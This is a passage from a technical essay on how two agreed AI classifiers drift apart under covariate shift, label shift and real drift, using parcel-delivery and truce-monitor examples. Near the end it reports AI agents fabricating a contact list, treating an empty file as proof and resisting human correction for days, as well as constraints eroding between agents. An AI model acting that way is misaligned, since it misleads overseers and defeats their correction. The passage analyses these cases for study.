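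The bad addresses show how loose this bound is. The agreed rule was wrong on 11% of parcels at signing and 18% later. Half the divergence is 25 points, the fall in the share of parcels with good evidence. No rule based on that evidence beats the agreed one, so λ is the sum of its two error rates, 11 + 18 = 29 points. The bound is therefore 11 + 25 + 29 = 65%, while the true error is 18%.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter bound by holding one of the two classifiers fixed. They define the disagreement discrepancy as

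Δ(h,h′) = ε_T(h,h′) − ε_S(h,h′)

Δ is negative when disagreement falls from the old data to the new. If y* is the true labelling, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h,y*) by definition. Nobody knows y* for the new events, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new. They assume that Δ(h,y*) ≤ Δ(h,critic), meaning that h's disagreement with the true labels increases no more than its disagreement with the critic. The critic's discrepancy, which they can measure, replaces both ½ d_HΔH and λ.

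For the parcels, the worst critic agrees with f_0 when everything is in order and disagrees with it when something is missing. Parcels with something missing rose from 25% to 50%, so the discrepancy is 25 points and the bound is 11 + 25 = 36%. This is twice the true error but far below 65%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image data sets with many kinds of shift. When they computed the bound from the networks' output scores, it held in 99% of cases for ordinarily trained networks. Four rival methods, which aim for an accurate estimate rather than a safe one, gave a figure at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The new bound was less precise, missing the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the rivals. It held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make old and new data look alike, because such training leaves few differences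 between the two for the critic to use.

The method also works when the other agent's labels replace the true ones. The buyer's agent knows f_A, so it can train a critic that agrees with f_A on the old events and contradicts it as often as possible on the new ones. If f_B is no worse than the critic, the new disagreement rate is at most the old rate plus the critic's discrepancy. The assumption about f_B is harder to defend here. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody picks the true labels to make a given classifier wrong, but a seller gains when its agent counts more parcels as delivered than the buyer's agent does, and it may have chosen its rule with that in mind.

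The critic also doesn't help with the balloons, unless the class of critics is so narrow that none of them can single out drones. If verdicts have been recorded by kind of event, summing over the kinds gives a better answer than either bound.

### Events that nobody had in view

The sum over kinds cannot be computed when a kind of event had no share at signing, because that kind has no d_k. Two agents that have always agreed may then give opposite verdicts from the first event of that kind onward. Rosenfeld and Garg say that no one can bound error under a shift without assumptions. Their own assumption amounts to a preference for simple labellings. If every fairly simple rule that fits the old data implies a low error on the new data, they take a low error to be more likely than a complicated true rule.

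That preference may not settle a dispute about a term, because two simple rules can fit the same past cases. Suppose every hostile act before the truce was an armed aircraft crossing the line. Both "an armed crossing" and "an act that endangers people on the other side" fit all of those cases. If someone then jams the radio beacons that guide civilian airliners, the act is hostile under the second rule but not the first, and neither rule is much simpler than the other.

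Friedrich Waismann, in his essay "Verifiability" (1945), called this feature of ordinary concepts their open texture. One of his examples is a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows gigantic. People have used the word "cat" without trouble for centuries, but that use does not determine whether the word applies to this creature. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961), with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park and a child's electric toy car that the rule's makers never considered. Hart held that somebody then has to choose whether the rule covers the car, because the rule does not settle the question. In the present notation, f_0 has no value for such an event, so the parties cannot test constancy there and can check only whether they agree.

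A large insurance dispute depended on a question of this kind. The drug maker Merck had "all risk" property insurance that excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by "any government or sovereign power", as the law firm K&L Gates reports in *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). In 2017 the malware NotPetya reached Merck through Ukrainian accounting software. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck cyberattack damages don't fall within policy exclusion for hostile/warlike action* (2023), it infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reports that a consultant for the insurers concluded Russia had probably orchestrated the attack, and that most of the 26 insurers invoked the exclusion.

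The insurers read the exclusion as covering any hostile act by a state, while Merck read it as requiring something like war. Both readings would exclude a bombardment, so the two sides could have renewed such policies for decades without noticing the difference. Many of the insurers had settled by the time the dispute reached the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). Carrier Management (2023) reports that the panel upheld a January 2022 ruling and found that the exclusion requires military action.

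DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) notes that the first judge thought it critical that the clause didn't mention cyberattacks, since both insurers and insured knew that they happened. The judge therefore treated the omission as evidence of what the parties had agreed. K&L Gates adds that the appeal court relied on the principle that exclusions must be read narrowly. Under that principle, the insurer loses when the wording leaves a doubt, even if f_0 has no value for the event.

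Two agents without a court could sign a default, for example that an event unlike any of the worked cases doesn't count until both parties say it does. They would still need a way to recognise such an event, and may disagree about that too. A classifier trained to tell old events from new ones, like the one that estimates the divergence, would be a reasonable candidate if both sides ran the same copy. After the ruling, attention turned to new wordings that insurers proposed for their war exclusions, which would give later policies a different f_0.

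The case also shows a weakness in the disagreement rate, which weights every event equally. NotPetya was one event among all the claims Merck made under those policies, but $1.4 billion depended on it.

### When agents retrain on the new mix

So far both rules have stayed fixed, but an owner who sees a new mix of events may retrain the agent on it. Whether this is harmless under covariate shift depends on the kind of model, even though the evidence still means what it did.

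Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, ask when drift between two periods leaves no single model that does nearly as well as possible in both. They call this H-model drift, after the class H of available models. According to their Corollary 1, virtual drift cannot cause H-model drift for nearest-neighbour methods (which copy the labels of the most similar past cases), decision trees or radial basis function networks. It can do so for support vector machines and for linear regression with squared error.

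The difference is in how flexible the model is. A flexible enough model can treat each kind of evidence separately. In the parcel example, it learns separate arrival rates for good and faulty evidence, and neither rate depends on how common the two kinds are. A rigid model has to use one simple formula for all events, so it does best by fitting the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Its best formula therefore changes when different events become common.

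The proof for the rigid models uses a small example that fits the truce. Suppose a flight is hostile if it approaches the line from either side. At signing, all flights take place west of the line, so those approaching it head east. A linear model learns "eastbound is hostile" and makes no mistakes. Later, all flights take place east of the line, and the best linear model becomes "westbound is hostile", even though the relation between evidence and fact never changed. A decision tree can represent the full rule, with one branch for each side of the line.

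Now suppose A uses a decision tree and B uses a linear model. After both retrain on the eastern flights, they may agree on every current event. If a flight then appears in the west, B classifies it the opposite way from how it would have at signing. Covariate shift has led to a change in criterion, though no owner decided to alter the rule.

The reassuring half of the corollary rests on strong assumptions:

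- P(y|x) must stay exactly the same.
- The model class must be able to approximate any function of the evidence as closely as one likes. A decision tree with a cap of three splits doesn't qualify.
- The result concerns the best model in the class, which a training run on limited data may not find.
- It guarantees that some model does well in both periods, and other models that were just as good in the first period may fail in the second.

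The last point matters most for new kinds of event. Hinder and colleagues describe two rules that are equally good on everything in the first period but differ on a kind of event that appears only in the second. Until that kind of event appears, training provides no basis for choosing between the rules. Two flexible agents could each learn a different one, and no one could tell from their earlier verdicts.

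Their experiments support this caution. They created controlled shifts from eight synthetic and three real data sets, then trained eight types of model on one mix of data and tested them on another, repeating this 1,000 times. Virtual drift alone significantly lowered accuracy for nearly every combination of model and data set, including those with decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. They then trained models on data from both periods together. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained most from the additional data, while naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine (three of the more rigid types) did not benefit.

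For parties to a deal, this suggests keeping the cases from when the deal was signed in the training data and adding recent ones to them, instead of replacing them. A flexible model trained on both loses little accuracy on the new events, and the old cases keep its verdicts on older kinds of event from changing. A linear model has to compromise between the old events and the new. Large neural networks are flexible, but a short round of fine-tuning on recent events may still change their verdicts on older kinds, and the corollary doesn't rule that out.

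### When the agreement itself moves the events

Cheap drones arrived for reasons unrelated to the truce. An agreement can also change the mix of events itself, since a party that wants to avoid a term's consequences has a reason to keep its actions just outside what the term covers.

Suppose the truce counts armed patrols "near the line" as hostile. Monitor A reads "near" as under 500 metres, and monitor B as under 520. At signing, patrols are spread evenly over the first 10 kilometres, so only 0.2% of them are in the 20-metre strip where the monitors disagree. Commanders on A's side know A's limit and order their patrols to keep just beyond 500 metres. Soon 15% of all patrols have moved into the strip, and the disagreement rate rises to a little over 15%. Avoiding the limit concentrates patrols at the edge of what counts as "near", where two similar rules are most likely to differ, whereas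 an outside cause might have moved them anywhere.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that influence the data they later receive. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if it is the best choice for D(θ), the distribution of events that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the events respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the events respond strongly, retraining may never converge. The parties to the truce could face a similar problem if they kept amending the limit. If they moved it to 600 metres, the patrols would gather just beyond 600, and a 20-metre gap between the monitors' readings would matter as much as before.

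The patrol example is pure covariate shift, because a patrol at 510 metres is as dangerous as before. Agreements can also cause real drift, for instance if the dishonest couriers started stealing because a doorstep photograph was enough to trigger payment.

Knowing whether the agreement caused a shift would help the parties, because if it did, they could expect an amendment to cause another. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a single model's predictions influence later data in a stream. The model alternates its predictions across groups of cases and across periods, in a checkerboard pattern, and the test checks whether later data follow the pattern. An agent bound by an agreement can hardly do this, because it would have to give some events verdicts it knows are wrong under f_0.

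The parties can instead check whether many patrols stay just beyond the 500-metre limit and few come just inside it. That pattern would point to the agreement as the cause, since there is no reason for cheap drones or bad weather to produce it at that particular distance. A term like "hostile act" has no number in it, so the parties would first have to work out where the boundary is between acts that count and acts that don't.

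## Label shift: the same act becomes commoner or rarer

Suppose the two truce monitors share a sensor that fires on 90% of hostile acts and 5% of harmless ones. Hostile acts make up 1% of events at signing and 20% later. Both firing rates stay the same, so P(x|y) hasn't changed and this is label shift. The table shows 10,000 events at each base rate (another name for P(y)).

| | Hostile acts are 1% | Hostile acts are 20% |
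|---|---|---|
| Hostile, alarm | 90 | 1,800 |
| Hostile, no alarm | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless, alarm | 495 | 400 |
| Harmless, no alarm | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 82% |

At signing, only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, because harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1 and flagging just 5% of them produces 495 false alarms.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. An alarm is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely after a hostile act as after a harmless event, so it multiplies the odds of hostility by 18. This factor is a property of the sensor and stays the same however common hostile acts are. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of 15%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, a probability of 82%.

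### Two ways to write the clause

The truce might define a hostile act as any event that sets off the sensor. The agreed rule f_0 then gives every alarm the same verdict at any base rate, so constancy and agreement both hold. Accuracy also hardly changes, with verdicts matching the facts on 9,495 of 10,000 events at signing and 9,400 later. But overall accuracy doesn't show a change that the parties would notice. At signing, 85% of the alarms that suspend the truce are false, and later only 18% are.

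Alternatively, the truce might count an event as hostile if the evidence makes an attack more likely than not. At signing, the probability of an attack after an alarm is only 15%, so the sensor alone can never suspend the truce. At a base rate of 20%, every alarm suspends it. As a result, 22% of events get a different verdict than they would have at signing. Constancy fails even though neither monitor has changed how it reads the words. The new verdicts are right on 94% of events, while the old ones would now be right on only 80%.

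The parties could reply that they agreed to a formula rather than a list of verdicts. The rule would then depend on the base rate as well as the evidence, and a monitor that recalculates when the base rate changes would be following it. That seems a fair reading, but it requires the parties to agree on the base rate too.

The verdict on an alarm changes when the odds of hostility before the alarm pass 1 to 18, a base rate of about 5.3%. A shift that doesn't cross such a threshold changes no verdicts. For example, the depot thefts lowered the chance of arrival for both kinds of evidence, but neither chance crossed 50%, so every parcel's verdict would have stayed the same under a "more likely than not" clause.

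An agent may apply a term as if its definition included a probability clause, even though nobody wrote one. As Souza and colleagues point out, classifiers typically learn to assign the most common class to each region of the evidence, and a change in P(y) can change which class that is. If an owner retrains a monitor on recent events, the monitor may start to label alarms hostile simply because most of the recent ones were.

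### One concept and two base rates

Now suppose monitor A assumes a base rate of 1% and monitor B assumes 20%. Both use the same sensor error rates and interpret "more likely than not" the same way. For each alarm, A calculates a probability of 15% and B calculates 82%, so they give opposite verdicts on every alarm. They disagree on 22% of cases if B is right about the base rate, and on about 6% if A is right.

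Whether the 5.3% point lies between the two assumptions matters more than how far apart they are. Monitors that assume 6% and 60% never disagree about this sensor, while monitors that assume 5% and 6% disagree on every alarm. If the evidence varied more in strength, A would need it to be at least 99 times as likely after a hostile act as after a harmless one, and B would need it to be only 4 times as likely. They would disagree only about evidence between those two thresholds.

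An agent's base rate is often implicit in its training data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on this data gives probabilities for a population in which half the people are sick. Likewise, a monitor trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events would put the probability of hostility after an alarm at 95%.

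If someone knows the new base rate, the correction is simple. Multiply each old probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) × P_new(y) / P_old(y), rescaled

Multiplying A's 15.4% for "hostile" by a weight of 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 gives 3.08. Multiplying its 84.6% for "harmless" by a weight of 0.80 / 0.99 gives 0.68. The corrected probability of hostility is 3.08 / (3.08 + 0.68) = 82%, the same as B's.

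### Estimating the new rate without new labels

Usually nobody tells the monitors which of the new events were attacks. They can still count alarms. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, were thinking of a similar problem in a clinic, where a model trained in August suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients in January instead of 0.1%. Their method, black-box shift estimation, has three steps:

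1. Run a fixed classifier on old events whose true labels are known, and record how often it gives each verdict for each true class. This table is its confusion matrix. For the sensor, the alarm rates are 90% and 5%.
2. Run the same classifier on the new, unlabelled events and count its verdicts. Here 22% of events set off an alarm.
3. Solve for the class frequencies that would produce those counts.

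If q is the new base rate, the third step is:

0.22 = 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q)

0.17 = 0.85q

q = 0.2

The classifier's verdict depends only on the evidence, so if P(x|y) is fixed, the error rates measured on old events still apply. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its error rates are known. Lipton and colleagues then use the ratios of new to old frequencies as weights for retraining, so each old attack would count 20 times and each old harmless event about 0.8 times.

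In 2002, Saerens and colleagues already described this calculation as the standard procedure, and offered an alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. The alternative is a form of expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating something when part of the data is hidden, in this case the true labels. It starts with the old base rate as its estimate. It then adjusts each new event's probability to account for the current estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats.

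For the sensor, the first estimate is 1%, which makes the probability 15.4% after an alarm and 0.1% after silence. Alarms make up 22% of events, so the average probability is 0.22 × 15.4% + 0.78 × 0.1% = 3.5%. Using 3.5% as the new estimate raises the probability after an alarm to 39% and the average to 8.9%. The next estimates are 14.8%, 18.1% and 19.3%, and they eventually settle at 20%.

The two methods agree here because the sensor's only output is whether it fires. When the output is graded, EM can also use the difference between a 60% case and a 99% case, which a yes-or-no output discards. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on balanced medical data and tested them on data where one class made up 20%. For diabetes, EM estimated that share at 24.8% and the confusion matrix method at 31.3%. Accuracy rose from 67% without correction to 76% with EM, close to the 78% achieved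 with the true share. But for liver disorders, the confusion matrix estimate was closer, at 21.5% against 24.6% for EM.

### Five answers from the same records

Even monitors with identical records can end up with different base rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compare five ways to estimate how often something is true from an imperfect judge's verdicts. Applied to the sensor, they give these results:

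| How the monitor estimates the base rate | Result | Verdict on an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Take the new share of alarms as it is | 22% | Hostile |
| Keep the base rate from signing | 1% | Not hostile |
| Adjust the new share of alarms by the old gap between base rate and alarms | 17% | Hostile |
| Apply the old chance of hostility given each reading | 3.5% | Not hostile |
| Use the error rates, as in the equation above | 20% | Hostile |

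Lee and colleagues show that only the method in the last row remains unbiased when the frequency of the true label changes but the judge's error rates don't. The 3.5% is a natural mistake for someone who assumes that 15% of alarms are still right, and EM gives the same figure if stopped after one round.

The right method still has a margin of error. Suppose each monitor measures the sensor's error rates on 100 attacks and 100 harmless events, then counts alarms among 1,000 new events. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points either way. When the true rate is 20%, this margin doesn't matter, because every estimate from 15% to 25% gives the same verdict. When the true rate is 1%, the range of 0% to just over 6% includes the 5.3% point, so two careful monitors with separate samples could get estimates on opposite sides of it.

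Correcting when the base rate has not changed can also slightly reduce accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues advise correcting only after a statistical test shows a change. Both monitors would have to use the same test, or one may correct while the other does not.

### How the correction fails

The most dangerous failure is a change in P(x|y), the probability of a sensor reading given the type of event. Suppose hostile acts stay at 1% of events, but harmless drones become popular and the sensor now fires on 20% of harmless events. Alarms rise to 20.7% of events. A monitor that still assumes a 5% false-alarm rate estimates that 18.5% of events are hostile and that each alarm has an 80% chance of being right, when the true chance is about 4%. Two monitors that make the same correction will agree with each other and suspend the truce because of harmless drones.

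The alarm count alone can't reveal the mistake, because any share of alarms between 5% and 90% fits some base rate. When richer evidence is available, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old events to the estimated frequencies and checking whether they resemble the new ones. If the monitors also recorded speed, this check would show that the reweighted old alarms came mostly from fast attack aircraft and the new ones mostly from slow drones.

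A confusion matrix can also be impossible to invert, in which case the equation has no single solution. The 0.85 in the equation is the alarm rate for attacks minus the alarm rate for harmless events, a difference statisticians call Youden's J. If the sensor fired equally often on both, J would be zero and the alarms would carry no information about the base rate. When J is small, errors grow in proportion to 1/J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of only 0.09 for Mistral Large when it judged another model's answers to biology questions. At that J, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive verdicts would become an error of about 11 points in the estimate, compared with 1.2 points for the sensor.

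Monitor A has this problem if it looks only at its own verdicts. At an assumed base rate of 1%, it labels every event "not hostile", so its verdicts have a J of zero and can't reveal that attacks have become common. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report a real case in which the automatic quality gate on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. No correction could recover the true rate from the gate's output. Monitor A can avoid this by using the sensor readings or its own probabilities, which Lipton and colleagues recommend when a class is too rare to be the top verdict.

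For rare events, the false-alarm rate matters most, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If the sensor's true false-alarm rate is 6% instead of the assumed 5%, a base rate of 1% is estimated as 2.2%. If the sensor detects 80% of attacks instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate only falls to 0.9%. If fewer than 5% of events happen to set off an alarm, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula, sets negative estimates to zero.

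Fiedler also warns against applying one set of error rates to different groups. On the biology questions, doing so led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. Suppose that in the truce 15% of one side's flights and 20% of the other's are hostile, but the second side flies quieter aircraft, so the sensor catches only 60% of its hostile flights. Applying the 90% figure to both sides gives estimates of 15% and 13%, which makes the more aggressive side appear more peaceful.

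EM also depends on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance of hostility are hostile. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that EM requires calibration for every class, not just the most likely one. Their alternative counts the classes of the most confident predictions, then corrects the remaining events one at a time and updates the count after each. It needs only the top label to be right after correction, and it beat EM on two standard sets of images. However, it would fail on the truce sensor, because a classifier that starts from a 1% base rate never ranks "hostile" first, so the count of hostile acts would start at zero and stay there.

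Another extension, *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), lets class frequencies change differently under different conditions. This would help if attacks became more common only at night, because a single corrected rate would be too low for the night and too high for the day.

### Clauses that survive the shift

A clause on the sensor reading needs no correction under label shift. Under a probability clause, the two monitors still agree if they use the same base rate and update it in the same way, though constancy fails whenever the rate crosses 5.3%. The parties therefore need to specify the records, the estimator and the period it covers. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer period reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current. If attacks were 1% of events for eleven months and 20% in the twelfth, a monitor that averages over the year would get 2.6% and one that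 uses only the last month would get 20%, so they would disagree on every alarm.

The parties could instead write a fixed base rate into the truce, such as "more likely than not, taking 1% of events to be hostile". This is in effect a clause on evidence, because the same reading always gets the same verdict. It protects constancy and agreement, but verdicts become less accurate as the true rate of hostile events moves away from 1%.

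Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which is to use the decision rule for the least favourable base rate, so the parties don't need to know the actual one. If the monitors must give each reading a fixed verdict, they minimise the worst-case error by calling every alarm hostile. That is wrong on 10% of attacks and 5% of harmless events, so the error rate can't exceed 10% at any base rate. But while attacks are rare, most suspensions are still unjustified. The parties could reduce these by requiring alarms from two sensors whose errors are independent. At a base rate of 1%, 77% of double alarms would be right, compared with 15% of single alarms, but the rule would miss 19% of attacks instead of 10%.

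## Real drift: the same evidence points to a different fact

Corrections for label shift fail when couriers fake photographs, because forgery changes the evidence recorded for missing parcels. A parcel that never came can then have the same record as one that did, so P(y|x), the probability of delivery given the evidence, falls for every parcel with a photograph.

### A thousand wrong payments

Suppose the buyer and seller agree to a simpler rule than in the earlier examples, under which a clear photograph of the parcel at the customer's door counts as delivery. When they sign, 99% of parcels with such a photograph have arrived. A few years later, anyone can fabricate one in seconds, and only 90% of parcels with a photograph have arrived. Both percentages are invented. The table covers 10,000 parcels with such photographs at each date.

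| | At signing | After cheap forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Payments released | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Goods arrived | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Payments released wrongly | 100 | 1,000 |
| Verdicts that match f_0 | 100% | 100% |
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 90% |

Both agents still apply f_0 to every photograph, so constancy and agreement are perfect, but the buyer pays for ten times as many missing parcels. An accuracy of 90% would satisfy the 85% limit used earlier, though a buyer who expected to lose one parcel in a hundred would probably have set a limit nearer 95%. Because the agents agree, the first objections come from customers, after the buyer has paid. Žliobaitė lists such delayed labels as typical of decision-making applications.

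If a genuine photograph still means arrival 99% of the time, 909 of the 10,000 photographs must be fakes. The other 9,091 account for 9,000 arrivals and 91 ordinary losses.

Whether the buyer should stop relying on the photograph depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a parcel is worth $40, and a $2 phone call to the customer always settles whether it arrived. Relying on the photograph costs the buyer an average of $0.40 per parcel at signing and $4 after the change. The call becomes worthwhile once more than 5% of photographed parcels are missing, because the average loss then exceeds $2.

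The buyer could also try to fix the problem alone. Suppose its agent adds a forgery detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs. The agent now rejects 727 fakes and 455 genuine photographs, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. But the seller's agent still accepts all 1,182 of those photographs, so the disagreement rate rises from zero to 11.8%. If both parties adopt the detector by amendment, they get the same gain in accuracy and no disagreement.

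### Forged photographs in practice

In one such forgery in Austin, Texas, a DoorDash driver accepted a food order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's door, according to Small's *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (2026). DoorDash banned the driver and refunded the customer, Byrne Hobart. ARY News' *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (2026) reports that Hobart admitted his own story would be "pretty easy" to fake, but that another Austin customer then described the same trick by a driver with the same display name. SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries* calls it a common occurrence with this driver, a stronger claim than one further complaint supports.

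Accounts differ on how closely the fake image matched the real door. Small writes that the real door looked nothing like it. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* finds a rough match in the leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat, but says that the flat lighting and airbrushed look show the image is fake. A rough match may be enough to satisfy an agreement between two agents, because neither has seen the door. The timing was a better clue, since nobody can deliver a meal the moment they accept the order. A rule that also required a plausible time and location would have been harder to satisfy with a fake image, unless the driver could falsify those as well.

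Organised fraud on delivery payments is older than this case. Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty in May 2025 to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from DoorDash through payments for deliveries that never occurred. Customers can forge evidence too. Husain's *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* reports that a café accused a customer of claiming a refund with an AI-generated photograph. If the accusation is true, a clause that lets the buyer answer the courier's photograph with its own is also open to forgery. None of these cases gives a rate of forgery, so they support the direction of the change in the example but not its size.

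### Weaker evidence and moving standards

The same evidence can also come to indicate a different fact without any dishonesty. If the location readings from couriers' phones were accurate to 5 metres at signing but only to 50 metres now, a courier recorded as "at the address" may be three doors away. A change in hidden context, such as the courier firm's unrecorded switch to subcontractors, has the same effect.

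These causes produce different errors. An ageing receiver makes some delivered parcels look misplaced and some misplaced parcels look delivered, so buyer and seller both lose a little. Forgers produce only false deliveries and have a strong incentive to pick expensive parcels, so the money lost can grow faster than the number of wrong payments. Forgers also respond to countermeasures, and Žliobaitė names adversaries as the primary source of drift in computer intrusion detection. But as long as both agents keep to f_0, forgery, ageing and unrecorded changes all break only accuracy.

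P(y|x) can also change because people start to count different things as delivery. Žliobaitė describes spam filtering as having both problems at once, because spammers keep changing their messages to get past the filter and people also change what they count as spam.

Suppose couriers leave one parcel in ten with a neighbour and record that they did. At signing, arbitrators in the trade treat such a parcel as undelivered, and f_0 labels it that way too. Some years later, arbitrators start to rule that it counts as delivered. The parcels and the records haven't changed. If the parties defined y as "the parcel reached the customer's own address", P(y|x) hasn't changed either, and the arbitrators' new view doesn't affect accuracy. If they defined y as "an arbitrator would call this delivered", P(y|x) for these parcels has gone from 0 to 1.

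The table assumes the second definition and ignores all other errors.

| Who adopts the new standard | Constancy | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | Holds | Holds | Fails on 10% of parcels |
| Both agents | Fails on 10% of parcels | Holds | Holds |
| Only the seller's agent | Fails for the seller's agent | Fails on 10% of parcels | Fails for the buyer's agent |

Better evidence might restore accuracy after a forgery, but it can't help here because everyone already knows where the parcel is. One of the tests must fail until the parties amend f_0.

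### When both parties move together

The case in the second row of that table can occur without any outside standard. Suppose each agent adjusts its rule to reduce disputes with the other. In January the seller's agent begins to accept slightly blurred photographs, so it counts an additional 1% of all parcels as delivered, and by the end of the month the buyer's agent does the same. In February the seller's agent accepts another 1%, and so on. The disagreement rate never rises above 1%. By December, 12% of parcels get a different verdict than they would have at signing, and constancy has been below the 95% limit since June. An audit that compared the agents only with each other would find nothing wrong in any month.

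Some of this adaptation is useful. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research on how people who work in pairs develop their own ways of referring to things, which makes their communication more efficient. Psychologists call such an understanding a conceptual pact. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out that these pacts belong to a particular pair. That causes trouble when a third party has to apply the term. Two agents may both have come to use "delivered" for any parcel with a scan, but an arbitrator would have only the text they signed to go by.

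Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "shared-understanding drift" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department. Agents in a shared environment keep adapting to each other until their vocabulary and conventions no longer match the facts or the task they were given, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. The report describes two channels for this drift. An agent's false output can enter a shared record, where other agents build on it. Agents can also gradually change their working interpretation of a task, which is the closer match for drift in an agreed term.

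As evidence for the first channel, Reid and colleagues cite *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), in which copies of GPT-4o repeatedly named the same object. With 24 copies and three equally good names, the group settled on one name, but the winner varied between runs. Each copy treated the others' arbitrary choices as evidence, so early accidents grew into a consensus. With two names, the winner varied between runs among 8 copies, but among 800 a weak bias made the same name win consistently.

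But no name was correct, so the copies had no agreed rule to drift from. Tanaka's mathematical model suggests that a firm rule would be fairly safe. When an agent chooses between two readings with probabilities p and 1 − p, the random push from sampling is proportional to 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is 0.5 for an agent that is evenly split, 0.02 for one that is 99% sure and zero for one that is certain. The push also has no preferred direction, so two agents that both start 99% sure of the signed reading would end up at the other one only about 1% of the time, if nothing else favours it. The model gives more reason to worry about events on which f_0 has no value, because two agents could settle on a shared answer largely by luck.

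For the second channel, the report cites the position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which argues that constraints weaken as agents summarise, delegate and communicate. In one of its illustrations, "do not delete outside auth" (a folder of login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". Its experiment, however, tests for privacy leaks by replaying 4,979 recorded runs. A filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but 68.8% of runs still leaked through internal messages or shared memory. A filter on every channel reduced those internal leaks to 4.6%. The experiment supports checking more than the final answer, but it doesn't measure whether two agents came to read a term differently.

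The case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans told them it did not exist. The agents agreed on something false and resisted correction, but the case does not fit Reid and colleagues' definition of shared-understanding drift, which must start without an error. The dispute was also over a fact rather than the meaning of a word. Two agents could plausibly start from a signed definition and talk each other out of it, but no one has measured how often this happens.

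### Following the standard or holding the rule

Suppose arbitrators now count parcels left with neighbours as delivered. The best argument for letting "delivered" follow their usage is that the parties could not list every event in advance, so they chose a term that couriers, customers and arbitrators also use. An agent that keeps to the old meaning will lose in arbitration, and the buyer's own customers may owe it money for parcels it refuses to pay for.

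The argument gets stronger as time passes. In 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled on an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate a Nicaraguan river for commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods. The court applied the present meaning, which includes carrying tourists, because the parties had used a general term in a treaty with no end date and must have expected the term's meaning to change. People who take this side put accuracy first and define y by the current standard.

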